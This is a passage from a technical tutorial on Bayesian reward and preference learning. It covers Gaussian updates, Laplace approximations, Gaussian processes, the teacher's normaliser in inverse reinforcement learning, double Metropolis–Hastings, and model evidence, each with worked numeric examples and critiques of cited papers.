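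With several weights, the grid needs a cell for every combination of values. The 625 candidates in Tsvilodub and colleagues' flight task are such a grid. Ten weights with ten values each need ten billion cells. At a million likelihoods a second, updating on one signal would take almost three hours with ten weights and about three million years with twenty. The grid also has to become finer as feedback accumulates, because the posterior eventually fits inside a single cell. Nearly all the computation then goes into cells with almost no probability.

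The integrals are also hard to compute by other methods. *Tight Bounds on the Laplace Approximation Accuracy in High Dimensions* (2023) calls high-dimensional integrals the central difficulty of Bayesian inference. In robotics, Bıyık's *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) finds that Bayesian learning becomes infeasible as the number of parameters grows, and mostly uses reward functions that are weighted sums of a few features.

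### The case with an exact answer

The update does not require computing the integrals when the prior over the weights is Gaussian and the teacher gives numeric ratings equal to the true utility plus Gaussian noise.

Take a single weight w with prior mean m and variance v. The teacher gives the rating y to an outcome whose feature has the value x, and the noise has variance σ². The logarithm of prior times likelihood is

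−(w − m)² / 2v − (y − xw)² / 2σ² + constant

Both terms are quadratic in w, so their sum is too, and the exponential of a downward-opening quadratic is a Gaussian curve. Collecting the terms in w² and in w gives the new variance v′ and mean m′:

1/v′ = 1/v + x²/σ²
m′ = v′ × (m/v + xy/σ²)

The precision is one over the variance. Each rating increases the precision, and the new mean lies between the old mean and the rating.

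With several weights, the learner keeps a list of means μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each weight and the covariance of each pair. If φ is the list of the outcome's features, the update is

gain: k = Σφ / (φᵀΣφ + σ²)
new mean: μ + k × (y − φᵀμ)
new covariance: Σ − kφᵀΣ

The bracketed term in the second line is the surprise, the difference between the rating and the one the learner expected. The gain determines how much the surprise changes each weight.

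For example, suppose the assistant learns separate weights for speed and cheapness, which need not sum to one because numeric ratings carry information about scale. Each weight starts with mean 0.5 and variance 1, and the noise variance is 1. The traveller rates a trip with scores (2, 1). The assistant predicts a rating of 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, but the rating is 3. The gain is (1/3, 1/6), so the prediction error of 1.5 raises the weight on speed by 0.5 and the weight on cheapness by 0.25. The traveller then rates a trip with scores (1, 2). The assistant now predicts 2.5, but the rating is 2.

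| | Mean, speed | Mean, cheapness | Variance, speed | Variance, cheapness | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| After rating 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.83 | −0.33 |
| After rating 2 | 1.05 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.20 |

The second rating was lower than the assistant expected, yet it slightly raised the estimated weight on speed. After the first rating, the assistant was fairly sure of the total 2 × speed + cheapness but not of how it divided between the two weights, so their covariance was negative. When the second rating lowered the estimated weight on cheapness, the estimated weight on speed had to rise to keep the total about the same.

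The new covariance depends on which trips the traveller rated but not on the ratings, so the assistant can work out how much a rating will narrow its uncertainty before asking for it. The posterior also stays the same size however many ratings arrive. For ten weights, the assistant stores ten means and 55 variances and covariances, instead of ten billion grid cells.

### Regression on a teacher's messages

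*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* applies this update to ordinary chat messages. The researchers paired 208 people to play ten levels of a game. In each pair, the learner had eight seconds per level to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. The teacher could see the shapes' values and sent the learner messages after each level. The three colours and three shapes made nine kinds of object, so a learning program had nine weights to infer.

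Each message's sentiment score, which runs from −30 to 30, serves as the rating. The program then decides which features the message is about:

- Praise or criticism, such as "Keep it up excellent", rates the objects the robot has just collected.
- Advice about an action, such as "Top left would have been better", rates the objects in that corner.
- A description, such as "I think Yellow is bad", rates the features it names.

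Teachers in the human pairs gave praise or criticism in 63% of levels, descriptions in 34% and advice about an action in 6%. They tended to begin with descriptions and move to praise as the learner improved.

Each weight starts with mean 0 and variance 25, which puts about 95% of the prior between −10 and 10. The noise variance is only 0.5, so the gain is 25/25.5. "The light-blue squares are high valued" scores 13, which moves the estimate for blue squares from 0 to 12.7 and reduces its standard deviation from 5 to 0.7. After one remark, the posterior is concentrated around a value that no object in the game can have. The researchers chose the noise variance by searching for a setting that worked well, so the posterior means may be useful for choosing objects, but the spread is a poor guide to how accurate those means are.

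They tested this "literal" program against two others, with 148 new people as teachers. A "pragmatic" version treated a neutral mention such as "pink circles" as praise, and lowered the weights of any features the teacher left out. The third program was a small neural network that had learned from the human games to predict the weights directly. Scores are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over the ten levels:

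| Learner | Score |
|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7% |
| Neural network | 35.0% |
| Pragmatic | 42.8% |
| Human | 44.3% |

The pragmatic program did nearly as well as the human learners, even though only the humans could see their score, which gave them extra information about the rewards. Its advantage over the literal program was 7.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9). The two added rules are shortcuts with hand-tuned numbers. Their success suggests that teachers convey much of their information through what they choose to mention. A likelihood for the choice of words could capture this more systematically.

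*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) studies the same problem in flight booking. After each request, its agent updates a posterior over weights on features such as price and carrier, so it can choose from new sets of flights without further instructions.

### Comparisons as cuts

Comparisons do not fit the exact update. Suppose first that the traveller never makes a mistake. Preferring trip A to trip B then shows only that

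w · (φ(A) − φ(B)) > 0

where w is the list of weights and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up. The weights that make this sum exactly zero form a line if there are two weights, and a plane if there are three. The answer cuts the space of weights along that line or plane and removes everything on one side.

In the running example, if the teacher makes no errors, the first answer shows that w is above 1/2 and the second shows that it is below 2/3. A uniform prior then becomes a uniform posterior between those values, with mean 0.58. With the three-candidate list, the same answers put all the probability on w = 0.5, which is at the edge of this range, because the list had no candidates inside it.

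When speed and cheapness have separate weights and the prior is a round Gaussian centred on zero, the teacher's first answer rules out half the plane of possible weights. The second leaves a thin wedge that holds about 5% of the prior's probability. The wedge starts at the origin and widens without limit, because error-free comparisons narrow down the ratio of the weights but not their scale.

Chajewska and colleagues make cuts of this kind with a standard gamble. They give the best outcome utility 1 and the worst utility 0, then ask whether the patient would prefer some other outcome for certain or a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The lottery's expected utility is p, so if the patient chooses the certain outcome, that outcome's utility is above p. The answer cuts the prior at a single value of one outcome's utility, and Chajewska and colleagues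 call what remains of a Gaussian prior a "strip" of a Gaussian.

That strip has a sharp edge, unlike a Gaussian. If the cut is at the prior mean, the remaining density is highest at the edge and falls away on one side only. The simple update doesn't work for a second answer, so Chajewska and colleagues fit a new Gaussian to the strip's distribution over the utility they asked about, and don't change how the other utilities depend on it. After a cut at the mean, a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation as the strip puts about 9% of its probability on values the answer excluded. They use the refitted Gaussian only to choose questions, and use the correct distribution to decide when to stop.

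Their method also assumes that every answer is free of error, although they note that people answer least reliably when they value the two options almost equally. This is less of a problem because the cuts were on average 0.21 away from the patient's actual point of indifference, on a scale from 0 to 1.

When the teacher makes mistakes, each answer multiplies the bell curve by an S-shaped curve instead of cutting it off at a sharp edge. The resulting posterior is usually still lopsided. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2024) explains that the posterior has a known form, called a skew Gaussian, if the S-curve is the cumulative normal distribution. It has no such formula if the S-curve is the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model.

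### The Laplace approximation

A common response is to use a Gaussian anyway. The Laplace approximation, in the description of *Dimension free non-asymptotic bounds on the accuracy of high dimensional Laplace approximation* (2022), replaces the logarithm of the density with a quadratic that matches it at its highest point. The program takes three steps:

1. Find the weights at which the log posterior is highest. These become the mean.
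2. Measure how sharply the log posterior curves downward there, using its second derivatives.
3. Invert that curvature to get the covariance.

With ratings and a Gaussian prior, the log posterior is already quadratic, so the result is exact. In the running example, the slope of the log posterior after both answers is

6 × logistic(3 − 6w) − 6 × logistic(6w − 4)

which is zero when 3 − 6w = 6w − 4, or w = 7/12 ≈ 0.583. The curvature there is −16.9, so the variance is 1/16.9 and the standard deviation is 0.243. The exact posterior has a mean of 0.557 and a standard deviation of 0.226. The approximation gives w a 63% chance of being above 0.5, close to the exact 61%, but it also puts 5% of its probability outside the range from 0 to 1.

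With only the first answer, the method fails because the density 2 × logistic(6w − 3) rises all the way to w = 1 and has no rounded peak to match.

More feedback usually makes the Gaussian approximation more accurate. If the traveller gave each of the two answers 25 times, the curvature would be 25 times as great and the standard deviation would fall to 0.049. The ends of the range would then be more than eight standard deviations from the peak, and the approximation would be almost exact.

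The Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives general conditions for this. The signals must be independent given the true weights, and together they must carry information about every weight. Repeated picks between the same two trips don't, since they reveal only one combination of the weights. The true weights must also lie inside the permitted range, with a positive and smooth prior density around them. When these conditions hold, the posterior approaches a Gaussian centred on the weights that best fit the feedback, and the prior's influence fades.

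The amount of feedback that guarantees this rises with the number of weights, d. Katsevich (2023), in *Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem*, proves that, for a large family of models, the number of signals, n, only has to be well above d², apart from a factor that depends on the model. Earlier proofs required n to be well above d³. Less feedback can be enough in special cases, such as numeric ratings with Gaussian noise, where n only has to be well above d under certain conditions on the prior. The error is the largest difference between the probabilities that the posterior and the Gaussian give to any event, and Katsevich's general bound on it is roughly d/√n times the model's factor. With ten weights, d/√n falls to 0.1 only after 10,000 signals, although the actual error may be smaller than the bound.

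Katsevich shows that the factor stays bounded for logistic regression when the inputs are random Gaussian draws. A Bradley–Terry model with feature weights is a logistic regression on the differences between the options' features. The result therefore applies when those differences are random Gaussian draws, but not directly when the learner picks each question based on earlier answers.

With less data, the prior still matters. *Finite samples inference and critical dimension for stochastically linear models* (2022) approximates the posterior in such cases by a Gaussian whose mean and variance both depend on the prior. The mean and variance of the Laplace approximation also depend on the prior, since it uses the peak of the whole posterior.

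### Utilities without fixed features

The methods so far assume that utility is a weighted sum of known features. A Gaussian process model doesn't need this assumption because it treats the utilities themselves as the unknowns. Chu and Ghahramani proposed using one to learn from comparisons in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2005).

Benavoli and Azzimonti's example is a person called Alice, whose favourite room temperature depends on whether she is exercising, working or relaxing. Her utility has three separate peaks between 10 and 25 degrees, which no weight on temperature could produce. Their Gaussian process has mean zero, and the covariance between the utilities of temperatures x and x′ is

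k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

The length scale ℓ determines how quickly the correlation between the utilities of two temperatures falls as the temperatures get further apart. With ℓ = 1.5, the correlation is 0.80 for 19 and 20 degrees, 0.41 for 18 and 20 degrees, and practically zero for 10 and 20 degrees.

Alice compares temperatures instead of rating them, so the exact update from earlier does not apply. It would apply if she gave numeric ratings with Gaussian noise, with one utility per temperature in place of each weight. After 19 error-free answers, none involving 18 degrees, the posterior leaves open whether she prefers 20 degrees to 18. After 40 answers, it gives a probability of almost 1 that she does, although she has never compared those two.

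The usual way to compute such a posterior when answers contain errors is the Laplace approximation. Bıyık uses it to learn how people want a robot to move, and picks it over a more accurate alternative because it is faster. The mean is the set of utilities that maximises

sum over answers of log P(answer | utilities) − ½ × fᵀK⁻¹f

where f lists the utilities and K holds their prior covariances. The new covariance is (K⁻¹ + W)⁻¹, where W is the downward curvature of the first term. This is the rule for ratings again, in which each signal adds to the precision. Because comparisons depend only on differences, Bıyık also fixes the utility of one arbitrary outcome at zero. *DT-PBO* (2025) still uses the same approximation.

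A teacher can give demonstrations instead of comparisons. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Koltun and Popović had people demonstrate driving on a simulated highway, where the aim was to go fast except near police cars. The reward learned from these demonstrations penalised speeding near the police, as the true reward did. Two earlier methods did not capture that relationship accurately.

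A Gaussian approximation can be substantially wrong when the feedback consists of comparisons. *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2020) compares the Laplace approximation with the exact posterior after seven comparisons. At a point right beside an option that had won both its comparisons, the approximation heavily underestimates both the average utility and how far the plausible values extend. A win shows that an option's utility is above its rival's but not by how much, so the posterior has a long upper tail that a symmetric curve cuts short. A learner can therefore make some of its largest errors on the options it is most likely to recommend.

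*A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (2020) reports that the approximation is inaccurate even after 45 comparisons among 25 points. Large-sample guarantees like Katsevich's are little help here, because with 25 unknown utilities they would need well over 625 comparisons, and every new option adds another unknown. Benavoli and Azzimonti therefore draw random samples from the exact skewed posterior.

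A learner can also become too confident if it makes the wrong assumption about noise. In one simulation, a draught changed how each temperature felt, so every comparison involving that temperature shared the same error. The model treated the errors in 80 comparisons as independent, so it fitted the noise as if it were part of Alice's utility and underestimated its uncertainty.

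## The evidence term and the teacher's normaliser

A Bayesian learner divides by two different totals. One is the evidence, which averages the likelihood over every utility function the teacher might have. The other sits inside the likelihood and adds up everything the teacher could have done instead. This is the teacher's normaliser, Z. For a choice between trips A and B, it is the denominator of the Bradley–Terry formula:

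Z(u) = exp(β u(A)) + exp(β u(B))

Z differs between candidate utility functions because people with different utility functions value the alternatives differently, whereas the evidence is the same for every candidate. Papers often call both totals "the normalising constant". In *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions*, Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay (2012) prefer the physicists' term "partition function" for Z, because it is a function of the unknown parameters rather than a constant.

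### What cancels

The evidence cancels whenever the learner only compares candidates, as in the odds in the first section. It also cancels in samplers that move from one candidate to another according to the ratio of their posterior probabilities.

Any other factor that is the same for all candidates also cancels. For example, the probability of a demonstration depends partly on chance events, such as a train running late. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the probabilities of these events cancel out of the posterior if the learner treats them as known, because they do not depend on the reward function.

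Z usually depends on the utility function. In the running example, the traveller prefers (3, 0) to (0, 3) and then (0, 4) to (2, 0), and beta is 1. The "bare score" below is the numerator of the likelihood, which is the exponential of the two chosen trips' total utility.

| | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare score | 44.7 | 33.1 | 24.5 |
| Z, question 1 | 12.8 | 9.0 | 12.8 |
| Z, question 2 | 26.0 | 10.1 | 7.2 |
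| Likelihood (score divided by both Zs) | 0.134 | 0.366 | 0.266 |
| Posterior | 0.175 | 0.478 | 0.348 |
| Posterior if the learner drops Z | 0.437 | 0.324 | 0.240 |

Without Z, the saver (w = 0.2) goes from least to most probable, because a saver values the cheap trip (0, 4) at 3.2. But a saver also values the rejected trip (0, 3) at 2.4, far above the 0.6 for the trip the traveller chose instead, and only Z takes the rejected trips into account.

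Dropping Z also makes the answer depend on an arbitrary constant. Adding 5 to every utility under the saver doesn't change the saver's preferences, but it multiplies the saver's bare score by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The assistant would then be more than 99.99% sure that the traveller is a saver. With Z, the numerator and denominator grow by the same factor, so the constant cancels.

The same mistake can occur when a program decides which of several tasks a recorded course of action suits best. *Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (2020) gives an example with two tasks, one of which has larger rewards. The program assigns each of two recorded courses of action to the right task only if it includes the partition function. Otherwise, it assigns both to the task with larger rewards.

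### The constant in the 2007 paper

Ramachandran and Amir write the probability of an expert's whole record as exp(αE)/Z, where α is their rationality parameter and E is the sum of the Q-values of the expert's actions. This is correct if Z covers the alternative actions under the reward function being evaluated. Their next formula gives the posterior as exp(αE) times the prior, divided by a new constant, Z′. They note that Z′ is hard to compute but that their sampler needs only posterior ratios. The evidence cancels in these ratios, but Z′ also contains Z, which differs between reward functions and does not cancel. In a later proof about the sampler's speed, they drop the normalising constant and work with αE alone.

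Omitting Z matters a great deal under the uniform prior. No reward function can give a higher E than the one that assigns the maximum reward, Rmax, to every state. Without Z, that reward function therefore maximises the posterior whatever the expert did, although it makes all actions equally good and so can't explain the expert's choices. With Z, it gives each of k available actions a probability of 1/k and has no special advantage. The speed proof probably still holds with Z included, because it assumes rewards so small that Z varies little.

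Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis called the bare exponential an ad hoc choice and "probably the weakest point" of the approach. Their own likelihood divides by a sum over actions. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also writes out the sum, but *CWAE-IRL* (2019) repeats the 2007 formulas with their two constants.

In *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) write the likelihood only as "proportional to" the exponential, omitting the denominator. They argue that a likelihood built from Q-values can cause irrational updates, in which evidence against a group of candidates makes the group more probable. Their counterexample miscalculates e⁻¹/(1 + e⁻¹) as 0.387. The correct value is 0.269, and with it the update goes in the expected direction. The missing denominator is a better reason to distrust the formula than this counterexample.

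### Doubly intractable posteriors

For a choice between two trips, Z has two terms and takes almost no computation. It becomes hard to compute when the teacher had a vast number of alternatives. Haran, Kang and Park (2026), in *Algorithms for Models with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, give the example of a physical system of 300 particles, each of which can be in one of two states, whose normaliser has more than 2 × 10⁹⁰ terms. A demonstration of 300 yes-or-no decisions would have as many alternatives.

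Murray and colleagues call such posteriors doubly intractable. A sampler avoids computing the evidence, but it needs infinitely many steps to be exact, and here every step requires a ratio of Zs that nobody can compute.

The same difficulty arises in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), where the teaching signal is a reward function that a designer wrote for a training environment. The alternatives are all the reward functions the designer could have written, and the learner must solve a planning problem to evaluate each one. The paper approximates the integral over these reward functions with a finite sample.

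In *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, Hoegerman and Losey study the problem for robot arms that learn from people guiding them through movements. The robot has to consider every path the person could have shown and every reward function the person could have in mind, and both sets are continuous.

Their working example has one unknown. A robot can hold a cup at any angle s from 0 (horizontal) to π/2 (vertical), and the person wants one of those two extremes. The rewards are

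wants horizontal: −5(s + 1)
wants vertical: −(π/2 − s)

Suppose the person demonstrates s = 0, exactly horizontal. The reward is −5 if they want the cup horizontal and about −1.57 if they want it vertical. With beta at 1 and even priors, a robot that ignores Z assigns only a 3% probability to the person wanting the cup horizontal, when the correct figure is 95%. Such a robot would infer vertical from every demonstration, because the formula for horizontal gives lower rewards at every angle. Dividing by Z corrects this by comparing the demonstrated angle with the other angles under the same formula.

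### Ignoring or approximating Z

Hoegerman and Losey prove that a robot can safely ignore Z if it is the same for all candidates. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, with weight vectors of length one, they say Z is constant only if the possible feature totals form a sphere centred at zero. That is stricter than necessary, since a solid ball would also work if the possible paths were spread through it equally in all directions. Real tasks rarely have either kind of symmetry. Hoegerman and Losey count *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* among the methods that do not explicitly account for Z, which seems unfair given the likelihood that paper uses.

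**Sampling.** The robot draws N paths at random and uses the average of exp(β × reward) in place of Z. This average estimates Z divided by the volume of the space of paths, which is the same for every candidate and cancels. The estimate improves as N grows, but with few samples and a high β, the sample can miss the high-reward paths that contribute most of Z. Haran and colleagues also point out that even if an estimate of Z is right on average, its reciprocal does not average to 1/Z.

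**Maximum.** The robot finds the best path under each candidate and uses that path's exp(β × reward) in place of Z. In the cup example with β at 1, this gives 83% for horizontal instead of 95%. Hoegerman and Losey argue that the error disappears as β grows, because the best path then dominates Z.

Their proof does not account for how quickly the reward falls away on either side of the best path. In the cup example, it falls five times as fast for someone who wants the cup horizontal, so the peak is a fifth as wide. At high beta, the maximum approximation therefore gets the odds wrong by a factor of about five, and raising beta further does not reduce the error. The odds are usually so lopsided that this makes no practical difference. But if the person holds the cup at 15 degrees, the correct probability that they want it horizontal is 83%, and the approximation gives 50%.

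### Double Metropolis–Hastings

A different approach avoids estimating Z. It builds on Metropolis–Hastings, a standard sampler that repeatedly proposes a move from the current candidate θ to a nearby one, θ′. In the simplest version, it accepts the move with probability

min(1, posterior of θ′ / posterior of θ)

In the long run, the sampler visits each candidate in proportion to its posterior probability. The evidence cancels in the ratio, but Z(θ) and Z(θ′) remain. The exchange algorithm of Murray and colleagues removes them with simulated data:

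1. Propose θ′.
2. Simulate a teacher with utility function θ′ who answers all the questions the real teacher answered.
3. Divide the prior times bare score of the real answers under θ′ by the same product under θ.
4. Multiply by the bare score of the simulated answers under θ divided by their bare score under θ′.
5. Move to θ′ with the resulting probability, or for certain if the result is above 1.

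Both sets of answers have the same Zs, which cancel because they appear once in the numerator and once in the denominator. *Bayesian Inference in the Presence of Intractable Normalizing Functions* (2017) describes the step as a proposal to swap the two data sets between θ and θ′.

Suppose the travel assistant's sampler is at the saver and proposes the middle candidate, w = 0.5. The middle candidate's bare score for the real answers is 33.1/44.7 = 0.74 times the saver's. A simulated traveller with w = 0.5 then picks (0, 3) and (0, 4), and the saver's bare score for those picks is 8.2 times the middle candidate's. The product of the two ratios is about 6, which is above 1, so the sampler moves. Averaged over all the picks the simulated traveller could make, the sampler accepts this move 89% of the time and the reverse move 32% of the time. The ratio of these rates is 2.7, which matches the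 correct posterior odds of 0.478 to 0.175, although the sampler never computed Z.

Step 2 requires an exact simulation, which is easy for two questions about trips but usually impossible for robot movements. Faming Liang's double Metropolis–Hastings replaces this simulation with a second sampler. In Hoegerman and Losey's version, this inner sampler starts from one of the person's demonstrations, makes small random changes to the path, and accepts or rejects each change according to its reward under θ′. The inner sampler doesn't need to compute Z because θ′ stays fixed.

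This approach sacrifices exactness. Hoegerman and Losey say their method learns the reward asymptotically, but Haran and colleagues explain that the theory requires both the inner and outer runs to become very long, which is impractical. With a short inner run, the outer sampler can converge to the wrong distribution, and the usual convergence checks would not reveal this.

Haran and colleagues recommend a check based on the shape of the log posterior. If the samples come from the true posterior, the average of the squared slope plus the curvature is zero. On simulated images of 30 by 30 cells in four colours, the check showed that each step needed at least 100 inner updates. They also tested an alternative that first estimates the likelihood's normaliser at a few parameter values, then interpolates between them with a Gaussian process. With 20 values, it passed the check and took 2.4 minutes,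 faster than any other acceptable setting they tried. This could suit reward learning in a fixed environment, where Z depends on the candidate but not on what the teacher did.

Another problem with Hoegerman and Losey's pseudocode for separate demonstrations is that it simulates one path and reuses it for every real demonstration. The exchange algorithm needs a separate simulated demonstration for each real one. Suppose the traveller answers the first question three times, picking (3, 0) twice and (0, 3) once. The correct odds of the middle candidate against the saver are 7.2 to 1. A sampler that reuses one simulated answer three times settles at 3.5 to 1, even if the simulation is perfect.

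### Tests with robots

Hoegerman and Losey compared the four methods in three simulated tasks, in which a robot arm pushed a box, closed a door or poured coffee. In each task, 100 simulated people with random reward weights gave three demonstrations each. Double Metropolis–Hastings had the lowest average error in every task, both for noisy people (beta 5) and for consistent ones (beta 25). Ignoring Z gave the highest average error.

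The advantage over the better approximations was smaller. For noisy people in the box task, the test statistics imply an average gain of about 0.8 standard deviations over ignoring Z, but only 0.3 over sampling and 0.4 over the maximum. The simulated people also followed the robot's model of a teacher exactly, but real people do not.

Ten real people then taught a robot arm three tasks by pushing it as it moved. The researchers knew which weights the robot should learn because they had first shown each person the ideal movement. They analysed the corrections both as separate signals and as a connected series. For a series, the robot uses one normaliser for all the corrections, and its model penalises large changes from one correction to the next.

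Treating the corrections as connected lowered the error, perhaps because people often used one correction to fix the previous one. With connected corrections, Double Metropolis–Hastings had lower error than each of the other methods and produced robot movements closer to what the person wanted. The analysis seems to treat ten people's results on three tasks as 30 independent observations, so the evidence is weaker than the reported significance levels suggest. The case against ignoring Z is still strong because it also follows from the mathematics, but the case for using Double Metropolis–Hastings depends more on these small tests.

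### Predicting the next answer

A learner that only ranks candidates can discard the evidence, but the number has uses of its own. It is the probability the learner gave to a signal before seeing it. After the first answer, the assistant expected the traveller to choose (0, 4) over (2, 0) with probability 0.510. After both, it expects (3, 0) to beat (0, 3) in a repeat of the first question with probability

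0.175 × 0.142 + 0.478 × 0.500 + 0.348 × 0.858 = 0.562

A very low value can serve as an alarm that something is wrong with the model, which a later section takes up.

*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) describes the evidence for a whole data set as the product of such predictions, each made from the data before it. For the two answers, the evidence is 0.500 × 0.510 = 0.255. If the answers had come in the opposite order, the predictions would have been 0.661 and 0.386, and their product would have been the same.

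### Comparing models of the teacher

A designer can also use the evidence to choose between assumptions, such as two values of beta. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, fitting beta to simulated short-sighted teachers made the rewards inferred from comparisons substantially more accurate, but the improvement for rewards inferred from stops was not significant.

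The ratio of two models' evidences is called the Bayes factor. It multiplies the odds between the models just as a likelihood ratio multiplies the odds between candidates. Four models of the traveller give these results for the two answers:

| Model of the traveller | Evidence | Bayes factor against random picks |
|---|---|---|
| Three candidates, beta 1 | 0.255 | 1.02 |
| Random picks (beta 0) | 0.250 | 1 |
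| Any w from 0 to 1, beta 1 | 0.235 | 0.94 |
| Three candidates, beta 4 | 0.177 | 0.71 |

The assistant learns little about beta from these numbers. If it starts with equal probabilities on betas of 0, 1 and 4, it ends with 37%, 37% and 26%. Choosing the beta with the highest evidence would not help much either, because that beta, about 0.45, still has evidence below 0.28. The two answers support opposite conclusions, and a random traveller would give both of them a quarter of the time, so no model has much room to improve on that.

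More answers could reverse the ranking. If the traveller gave each of the two answers ten times, beta 4 would have about 18 times the evidence of beta 1. Beta 4 has low evidence after two answers because only the middle candidate makes both answers likely, and that candidate has a prior probability of just one third. This factor of one third applies only once, while the advantage from the middle candidate's better predictions grows with every answer.

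### The penalty for spread-out models

The evidence includes this penalty automatically, because a model that allows many kinds of behaviour must divide its probability among them and so gives less to whatever actually happens. Lotfi and colleagues use the example of Mercury's orbit, which did not quite fit Newton's theory. An undiscovered planet could have explained many possible orbits, but general relativity allowed very few, including the observed one, so it had the higher evidence.

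Lotfi and colleagues also give a rough formula for the penalty:

evidence ≈ best likelihood × (width of posterior / width of prior)

When w can be any number from 0 to 1, the best likelihood for the two answers is 0.387. The evidence is 0.235, so the penalty is a factor of about 0.6.

High evidence does not guarantee good predictions in future. Lotfi and colleagues point out that a model with a vague prior may predict the first few signals badly and then improve quickly. Its evidence will always include those early errors, even if its posterior now predicts better than any other model's. They suggest leaving the first predictions out of the product, and in their experiments the resulting score predicted performance on new data better than the full evidence did.

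The evidence also ranks only the models a designer thought to compare. *Bayes factor consistency* (2016) notes that, given enough data, the evidence is guaranteed to favour the right model only if one of the models includes the true data-generating process.

### Wide priors

Llorente, Martino and colleagues (2022) warn in *On the safe use of prior densities for Bayesian model selection* that a wide prior is a cautious choice for estimating weights but not for comparing models. Depending on the prior, the evidence can fall anywhere between the lowest and highest likelihood of any candidate.

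Suppose a designer wants to allow for travellers who dislike speed or low prices, and spreads the prior on w evenly from −5 to 6. The posterior changes only moderately, with 89% of it still between 0 and 1. But the evidence falls from 0.235 to 0.024, because the new range is 11 times as wide and most values in it fit the answers badly. The Bayes factor is now about 10 to 1 in favour of a traveller who picks at random, although nothing about the traveller has changed.

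Making the range another ten times wider would leave the posterior practically unchanged but cut the evidence by another factor of ten. *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood* (2017) observes that this kind of sensitivity is hard to notice because it comes from features of the prior that do not affect the posterior. A designer who plans to compare models should therefore base the width on knowledge about travellers and check whether the comparison holds for other reasonable widths.

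### Improper priors

An improper prior, such as a constant density c over all real values of w, has an infinite integral. The posterior can still exist, because c appears in both the numerator and the evidence and cancels. After the traveller's two answers, the likelihood integrates to 0.264 over all values of w, so the posterior density is the likelihood divided by 0.264.

But the evidence is c × 0.264, and c can be any positive number, so a designer could make this model beat or lose to any other by choosing c. Llorente and colleagues conclude that improper priors cannot be used to compare models by their evidence.

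A parameter that both models share is an exception. *Criteria for Bayesian model choice with application to variable selection* (2012) explains that both models can use the same improper prior for it, since the arbitrary constant cancels in the Bayes factor. Another option is to use some of the data to turn the improper prior into a proper posterior, then compare how well the models predict the rest. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) proposes replacing the Bayes factor with a different measure of how well each model predicts the data.

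An improper prior sometimes gives no posterior. After only the first answer, the likelihood approaches 1 as w grows, so the area under it is infinite and the learner cannot normalise it. The second answer solves this by making large values of w improbable.

Ramachandran and Amir's suggestion of a constant prior over all reward functions has this problem however much data the expert provides. Adding the same number to every state's reward does not change the expert's behaviour, so the likelihood stays constant in that direction whatever the expert does. Fixing one state's reward at zero removes that direction but may not be enough. If some reward function makes every observed action strictly the best, multiplying its rewards by larger and larger numbers keeps raising the likelihood. A prior restricted to a bounded range of rewards, or a Gaussian prior, avoids both problems.

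## Approximating the posterior in large problems

Demonstrations take the most computation to learn from of any teaching signal. The assistant needs only two utilities to calculate the probability that a traveller picks the train over the coach. But to calculate the probability that the traveller walks to a particular station, it needs Q for that step and for every alternative. Q depends on the best journey from wherever each step leads, so the assistant has to solve a planning problem for each candidate utility function before it can score any step.

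Planning for one reward function takes a fraction of a second in a small network. But Chan and van der Schaar (2021) point out in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it can take hours in tasks complex enough to need a neural network, and that a sampler would have to repeat it thousands of times. At an hour each, planning for 10,000 candidate reward functions would take more than a year.

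### Sampling reward functions

PolicyWalk, the sampler that Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, is a form of Metropolis–Hastings. Its samples make up a Markov chain, a sequence in which each candidate depends only on the one before. PolicyWalk gives each state its own reward and works like this:

1. Start from a random point on a grid of possible rewards, and find the policy that is optimal for it.
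2. Pick a neighbouring point on the grid at random.
3. Calculate Q for the new rewards, assuming that the expert keeps the old policy.
4. If some action now beats the one the policy prescribes, find the new optimal policy, starting the search from the old one.
5. Move to the new point with probability min(1, new posterior / old posterior). Otherwise stay.
6. Record the current rewards and go back to step 2.

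Steps 3 and 4 avoid most of the planning. Under a fixed policy, Q is a weighted sum of the rewards, which takes little computation to recalculate. A small change in the rewards often leaves the best policy unchanged, and when it changes, a few steps of planning are usually enough to update it.

Ramachandran and Amir proved that for a problem with N states and a uniform prior, the number of steps PolicyWalk needs grows only with N², provided the largest allowed reward shrinks in proportion to 1/N. This condition restricts the posterior, although they say it is no real restriction because multiplying all rewards by a constant afterwards does not change the best policy. If beta stays fixed while the rewards shrink, every candidate predicts nearly random behaviour, so the demonstrations can shift the odds between candidates by no more than a constant factor. Raising beta to compensate restores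 the information in the demonstrations, but the bound on the number of steps then grows exponentially, so the theorem guarantees fast sampling only when there is little to learn from the demonstrations.

### Sampling values instead

ValueWalk, the sampler in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoids planning by reversing the calculation. It proposes Q-values and works out which rewards they imply:

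R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × average over next states s′ of [ highest Q(s′, a′) ]

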